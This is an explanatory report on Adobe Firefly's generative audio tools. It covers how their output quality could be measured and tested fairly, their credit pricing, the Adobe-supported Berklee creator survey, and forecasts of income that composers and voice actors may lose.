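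CLAP has a particular weakness that matters for Firefly. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MQAScore*, had 11 musically trained annotators make simple choices, such as which of two moods suited a clip or which of two clips contained an instrument. The researchers then counted how often automatic methods made the same choice. Guessing would be right half the time. Four of the qualities they tested correspond roughly to Firefly's prompt tags:

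| Quality | Firefly tag | Agreement between annotators | Qwen3-Omni | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Style | 92.5% | 85.0% | 71.7% |
| Instrument | Style | 82.3% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| Mood or theme | Vibe | 84.6% | 86.4% | 54.5% |
| Intended use | Purpose | 82.5% | 85.4% | 63.4% |

CLAP was barely better than guessing on mood, the first thing a Generate Music user chooses. Qwen3-Omni, an AI model, answered a yes-or-no question about each quality and agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. It is a promising replacement for CLAP, but the study was small and used an existing collection of music clips. Lee and colleagues have not yet applied the method to generated music in a full study.

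Replacing FAD is also difficult. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a newer measure, MAD, whose rankings matched listeners' more closely, but its developers validated it on only one collection of preferences. Other researchers train models to predict people's ratings, but some of these models overrated pop because they had learned to associate genre with quality. There is still no standard measure of long-range structure, so automatic scores cannot reliably show whether a five-minute track, the longest Generate Music can produce, develops coherently.

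### What a fair test would need

A test has to treat every tool alike. *Music Arena* (2025), a paper on a live voting platform for music models, argues that scores are more consistent when all models go through the same procedure with the same pool of listeners. Modrzejewski and colleagues list what a good listening test should report, including how the researchers chose the prompts, who the listeners were and how they set the loudness. For Generate Music, a test along these lines could work as follows:

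1. Choose perhaps 50 varied videos, and write a prompt for each before generating any music. Use the same prompts and durations for every tool.
2. Generate several tracks per prompt and keep them all, including the bad ones.
3. Hide the tools' names, shuffle the tracks and match their loudness. Have several people rate each track, so that one harsh listener does not decide the result.
4. Collect separate scores for sound quality, match to the prompt and fit to the video. Listeners should judge sound quality before they see the prompt or the picture.

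Researchers need to keep several tracks per prompt because Firefly users pick from four. If half of all tracks were usable and their quality was independent, about 94% of batches would contain at least one usable track. But Clark's four unpleasant whistles suggest that tracks from one prompt often fail together. Researchers should therefore report both the average quality of the tracks and the quality of the best track in each batch.

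Scoring production quality and fit separately would show whether a well-produced track was wrong for the scene. The score for fit also needs a control, because cheerful background music suits many videos. Researchers could play some videos with a track generated for a different video. If listeners rated the swapped tracks as highly as the matched ones, the tool would be making agreeable music without fitting it to the video.

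The other two tools need slightly different tests. For speech, every model should read the same scripts, first with its default settings and then after users have had a fixed amount of time to correct the reading, since Firefly Speech has more correction tools than the ElevenLabs model. For sound effects, researchers should give each voice-guided tool the same vocal imitation of a lion's roar, then ask listeners whether the result sounds like a lion and whether the roar starts when the lion opens its mouth.

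## What it costs, who uses it and whose paid work is at stake

Customers pay for Firefly's audio tools with generative credits, which come each month with an Adobe plan and can also be spent on AI video, translation and some images. The audio tools have no separate subscription, and unused credits expire at the end of the month.

### What each sound costs

The rates in Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ*, updated on 27 November 2026, are as follows:

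| Tool | Rate |
|---|---|
| Generate Music | 20 credits per minute |
| Generate Sound Effects | 10 credits per generation |
| Generate Speech, Firefly model | 10 credits per 1,000 characters |
| Generate Speech, ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 15 credits per 1,000 characters |
| Generate Speech, Eleven v4 | 20 credits per 1,000 characters |

The rates are the same as in April, except for the addition of Eleven v4. A one-second sound effect, such as a door slam, costs as much as 30 seconds of music. Video costs far more than any of the audio tools. Five seconds of Firefly video at 1080p costs 500 credits, enough for 25 minutes of music.

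Generate Music makes four variations at a time, and one charge probably covers all four, although the FAQ doesn't say so. The sound-effects tool also returns several variations, and Adobe charges for those "per generation". Adobe advertises up to 200 sound effects a month on its 2,000-credit plan, or 10 credits each. In a reply to the forum post *Question About Firefly Image Generation Credits* (MD Bilal347996596kvo, 2025), SamarthS wrote that four images from one prompt count as one generation. But Adobe charges for music by the minute, so four one-minute tracks could in theory count as four minutes. Users can check the price before they click Generate. For a two-minute track, it should be 40 credits in total, not 160 (40 for each variation).

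Adobe deducts credits when a generation starts and says it typically refunds them within minutes if the generation fails to complete. The refund is for technical failures, so users do not get credits back for a finished track they dislike.

### What "available to all" means

Anyone with a free account can try the tools, but Adobe doesn't say how much audio they can make. In the April 2026 version of Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ*, free users received a small number of credits. By November, Adobe was offering them "a limited number of free daily generations" on some models. Adobe can change the number, the features and the models at any time, so a free account is unreliable for making a weekly video series.

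The Next Web wrote that Adobe was "buying habit" with the August launch. In this view, creators who assemble a project in Firefly for little or nothing will later pay for the parts needed to finish it.

Some paying customers can also generate very little audio. Adobe's *Creative Cloud Generative AI features* classifies all three audio tools as premium. Subscriptions to a single program such as Premiere did not include premium features in April, but now they do. Anyone who took out such a subscription on or after 17 June 2025 gets 25 credits a month, enough for two sound effects or 75 seconds of music, while earlier subscribers get 500. The "unlimited" generations that Adobe advertises with its Firefly plans are for standard features, so they don't include audio.

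### The price of a two-minute video

Suppose a creator wants music throughout a two-minute video, a voiceover of 1,800 characters (about 300 words) and six sound effects. With the Firefly speech model, the cost is:

- Music: 2 × 20 = 40 credits
- Speech: 1.8 × 10 = 18 credits
- Sound effects: 6 × 10 = 60 credits

The total is 118 credits, or 120 if Adobe rounds the script up to the next thousand characters. Using Eleven v4 for the voice would raise the total to 136.

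A plan with 2,000 credits covers 16 such videos if the creator accepts the first batch of everything, which is optimistic. In the first VidTune study, creators made an average of 15 music tracks each for their own videos. In Firefly, that would take four batches and 160 credits, which raises the total for one video to 238 credits and cuts the number of videos to eight.

CostBench's *All Adobe Firefly Plans & Pricing*, a third-party price tracker, gave these US prices on 19 November 2026:

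| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month | Videos at 118 credits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly Standard | $9.99 | 2,000 | 16 |
| Firefly Pro | $19.99 | 4,000 | 33 |
| Firefly Pro Plus | $49.99 | 10,000 | 84 |
| Firefly Premium | $199.99 | 50,000 | 423 |

On the first three plans a credit costs half a cent, so the sound for the example video costs about 59 cents, or $1.19 with four batches of music. Only Premium is cheaper per credit, by about 20%. These figures assume the customer uses every credit. A Standard subscriber who makes only one video a month pays $9.99 for its sound.

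According to PetaPixel's *Adobe Now Sells Firefly Plans but Photographers Don’t Need Them Yet* (2025), the Standard plan's $9.99 price was a promotion that Adobe planned to end with an increase in March 2025. The price is still $9.99, so either the increase never came or Adobe later reversed it.

Customers who run out of credits can buy more, but larger packs aren't always better value. In South Korea, Adobe charges ₩39,600 a month for 7,000 extra credits and ₩67,100 for 10,000, so each credit costs about 19% more in the larger pack.

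### Stock music, narrators and other generators

Two minutes of Firefly music costs about 20 cents in credits. Audiosocket, a music-licensing company, says a licence to use a track in a video costs independent creators $49 to $599 on average, but gives no source. That comparison overstates the savings for many creators, because they don't buy tracks one at a time. In 2025, several stock-music libraries charged individuals roughly $10 to $20 a month for unlimited downloads, and YouTube's own Audio Library is free. A creator who already uses one of these may save time with Firefly, but won't save much money.

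The difference is much larger for speech. The 1,800-character voiceover costs 9 cents with the Firefly model, while a professional narrator in the United States would typically charge a few hundred dollars for a short corporate script. Beginners on freelance marketplaces charge far less. The saving grows if the client keeps rewriting the script, because a creator can generate a new version almost instantly instead of recording it again, as the music distributor RouteNote points out. A synthetic voice is a closer substitute for a narrator in a safety briefing than in a film trailer, which needs a more nuanced delivery.

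Firefly is not the cheapest source of AI music. In 2025, Suno's $10 plan allowed up to 500 songs a month, or 2 cents each, compared with about 5 cents for each of Firefly's four two-minute variations. Suno has since moved to cap downloads, which may make that plan less useful to someone who needs files for a video.

### Who took part in the Berklee survey

The survey Adobe cited at the launch covers music in online video generally, including AI music from any company, so it can't show how many people use Firefly. The Berklee Emerging Artistic Technology Lab (BEATL) published it in June 2026 as *In Sync: Music and Video 2026*. The research company Praxia Insights surveyed 1,003 people, of whom 51.9% were video creators, 36.5% musicians, 4.2% both equally, 5.5% marketers and 1.9% music supervisors, who choose music for productions.

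Praxia advertised the study in dozens of LinkedIn and Facebook groups and on two recruitment platforms, Respondent.io and Pollfish, according to Music Connection's *BERKLEE STUDY REVEALS VIDEO HAS BECOME ESSENTIAL TO MUSIC CAREERS*. Participants applied, were screened and received $5. The researchers set targets for each role in advance.

This is a reasonable way to reach a scattered profession, but it doesn't produce a random sample. The percentages describe people who belong to these groups and were willing to fill in a survey for $5, and a different mix of roles would have changed them. Adobe says every respondent uses music in their videos and nearly 80% post video daily or several times a week, but both figures may partly reflect the screening. Music supervisors made up 1.9% of the sample, or about 19 people, which is too few for firm conclusions about them.

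### How many of them use AI music

The most quoted figure, 32.7%, changed its meaning slightly on the way to the press. 9to5Mac wrote that 32.7% of respondents were "using AI-generated music". In Berklee's *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync*, it is the share who "have used AI-generated music as the final audio track in published content". A person who did that once counts, and so does one who does it every day. Other questions gave quite different results:

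| Group | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Use generative AI tools to find or create music for a video | 19% |
| Musicians | Use AI for full backing tracks in finished work | 26.2% |
| Creators just starting out | Use AI-generated music in video in any way | 55.6% |
| Full-time creators | Use AI-generated music in video in any way | 91.5% |

The 19% figure is probably the best guide to ordinary habits. AI ranked well behind sounds saved from TikTok and Instagram (45.5%), the YouTube Audio Library (41.4%), music built into editing apps (34.6%) and people's own collections (30%).

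Adobe's figures on barriers to using music are harder to match with Berklee's. 9to5Mac and RouteNote both credit Adobe with the finding that 43.2% of respondents named legal and copyright risks as a barrier and 38.9% named licensing costs. 9to5Mac called legal risk "the main barrier", while RouteNote called it a major one. Berklee's published highlights include neither number. They cover a narrower question about popular or recognisable music, for which the most cited barrier was cost (42.9%), followed by confusing licensing (33.6%), inconsistent platform rules (32.9%), and copyright strikes or Content ID claims (32.3%).

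Both sets of figures could be right if they come from different questions. But Adobe was selling a tool whose main attraction is legal safety, and legal risk ranked first in the figures it gave the press.

### What Adobe's support involved

Press accounts differ on Adobe's role in the survey. 9to5Mac wrote that Adobe conducted it with Berklee. The Next Web wrote that Adobe funded it. Radio Facts' *Berklee Study Examines the Growing Role of Video and AI* reported that Adobe supported the project but took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

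Berklee says in its press release that it commissioned the study, Praxia conducted it and Adobe gave support. "Support" probably means money, but Berklee doesn't say how much. In a later version of the survey's web page, *In Sync*, Berklee adds that Praxia led the design and analysis, that respondents did not know who the client was and that Adobe did not control recruitment, answers or analysis. These safeguards are useful, but Adobe could still have suggested topics or questions, which can shape a survey as much as the analysis does.

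Berklee also toned down its conclusions between the two versions of the page, though the figures stayed the same. In the first, it wrote that success increasingly depends on "adapting to emerging AI-powered workflows". In the second, it wrote only that artists should understand the effect of generative AI on "some workflows", and it mentioned serious questions about rights, pay, consent and creative control.

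Berklee and Adobe were due to present the findings on 4 June at BEATL's AI Music Summit in Boston, where Berklee students protested outside, as Hypebot's *5 Insights From Berklee’s AI Music Summit* (2026) reported. One protester, Theo Wheeler, said students wanted to learn how to deal with AI's impact on their careers rather than how to use the tools, according to ArtistDirect's *Berklees AI Music Summit Sparks Debate Over AIs Role* (2026).

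### What other surveys add

Two more surveys from 2026 come from companies that sell stock music. Epidemic Sound surveyed 3,000 professional creators in Britain and the United States and found that 94% used AI tools of some kind and 30% used them to make content entirely with AI, according to Net Influencer's *Over 90 Percent of Creators Use AI as Licensing Gaps Persist*. Uppbeat surveyed 1,792 creative professionals and found that only 6.7% considered fully AI-generated content acceptable, according to Hypebot's *Where Artists Draw the Line on AI*. The results don't strictly conflict, because the samples and questions differ. Creators may also use AI for a backing track and still object to a fully synthetic video.

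Some musicians use AI tools that could also take paid work from them. Moises and Water & Music asked 1,021 musicians who already used AI what they had done with it in the past year. The most common answer by far was separating a recording into its parts (70.8%), which helps with practice and remixing. But 40% had generated accompaniment or backing tracks, work that might otherwise have gone to a session player, and 24% had generated a full song from a text prompt. Moises makes AI software for musicians, so it has a stake in the subject.

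### Forecasts of lost income

RouteNote expects background music, including production, stock and corporate tracks, to be among the first parts of the music industry that AI affects heavily, because these tracks only have to suit the content they accompany. This opinion is plausible, and Generate Music makes this kind of music.

Studies for royalty-collecting societies have estimated how much of music creators' income AI puts at risk. The consultancy Goldmedia, working for GEMA in Germany and SACEM in France, used existing data, 16 expert interviews and an online survey of 15,073 members in late 2023. Its January 2024 report projected that 27% of creators' income would be at risk by 2028. At the end of 2024, CISAC, the international federation of such societies, published a study by PMP Strategy that put the figure at 24% worldwide. That study also projected that AI would account for about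 60% of music libraries' revenue by 2028.

These projections were made before Firefly could generate music. The organisations that paid for them collect money for songwriters and want AI companies to pay for training. Their members' fears are real, but even a large survey of those fears can't show how much income anyone will lose.

CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives for a report published in January 2024. About a third expected AI to displace sound editors within three years, and about a quarter expected the same for sound designers. That period is almost over, but the survey measured expectations, not actual job losses. Generate Sound Effects makes individual effects for short clips, so it competes more directly with companies that sell ready-made effects than with people who design the sound of a whole film.

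### Measuring actual losses

To measure lost work, researchers have to compare work that AI can do with similar work that it can't, before and after the tools arrive. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu did this for a large freelancing platform in *Who Is AI Replacing?*. After ChatGPT appeared, job posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Image generators had a similar effect, reducing posts for image creation by 17%.

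This is good evidence that generative AI can quickly reduce demand for freelance creative work, but it doesn't give a figure for composers or narrators. A similar study of library music could compare licence sales of generic background tracks with those of recognisable songs. For narrators, it could compare work on training videos with character roles. It would still be hard to separate Firefly's effect from that of Suno, ElevenLabs and other tools that were available earlier.

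In 2025 the train company ScotRail was using a synthetic voice called Iona for announcements that the voice actor Fletcher Mathers had previously recorded. Another actor, Gayanne Potter, then recognised Iona as a version of her own voice, based on recordings she had made for a speech technology company, and objected to its use.

Some buyers will keep paying for music made by people. MediaTracks, a production-music library, reports a survey in which nearly half of respondents would work only with human-made music and 97% wanted to know whether a track was AI-generated. Cyanite, which makes search software for music catalogues and appears to be reporting the same survey, says the respondents often license music for their work. But these are library composers' existing customers, and the sample probably did not include people like a shopkeeper making a first promotional video.

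### What union agreements can do

Voice actors have won protection mainly against companies that copy them. In July 2025, members of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, ratified a video-game contract after a long strike over AI. The contract requires employers to get an actor's informed consent to make a digital replica and to tell the actor how it was used. During a strike, actors can also withdraw permission to generate new material from their replicas. A 2024 agreement between the union and Narrativ, an online marketplace, lets members license copies of their voices for audio adverts and approve each advert.

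Neither agreement helps an actor whose client stops hiring. A company that picks a stock voice from Firefly's menu has not copied the narrator it used last year, and it may never have signed a union contract. Library composers are in an even weaker position because most are freelancers with no collective agreement.

### Whether these videos ever had a budget

At the 2025 beta launch, Adobe defended Firefly as "a tool for, not a replacement of, human creativity", Engadget reported. A more specific reply to the worry about jobs is that such tools mostly serve people who would never have paid for music or a narrator. The Letter Two similarly described Generate Speech as an option for those unable to hire professional voice talent.

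In the Berklee survey, the most popular sources of music cost the creator little or nothing, so an AI track will often replace another free one. Musicians can still lose income, because TikTok pays rights holders for the songs that its users get for free.

Other evidence suggests that creators are also using AI music in paid work. In the survey, full-time creators were much more likely to use it than beginners, although they are more likely to have a budget. Madeline Salazar, one of the two creators in Adobe's launch announcement, recommended Generate Music for videos she makes for brands, where "there is always the complication of licensing the background music". Without the tool, she would presumably have licensed a track.

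The reply can be true of most videos and the losses can still be serious. As a rough formula:

lost licence income = AI tracks used × share that would have been licensed × price of a licence

Suppose creators used 1,000 Firefly tracks and 5% of them, a share invented for this example, replaced a $49 licence. Libraries and their composers would lose 1,000 × 0.05 × $49 = $2,450, even though the other 95% of the videos had no music budget. The creators would have spent about $200 in credits on the music. Neither Adobe's survey nor the forecasts include the real share.
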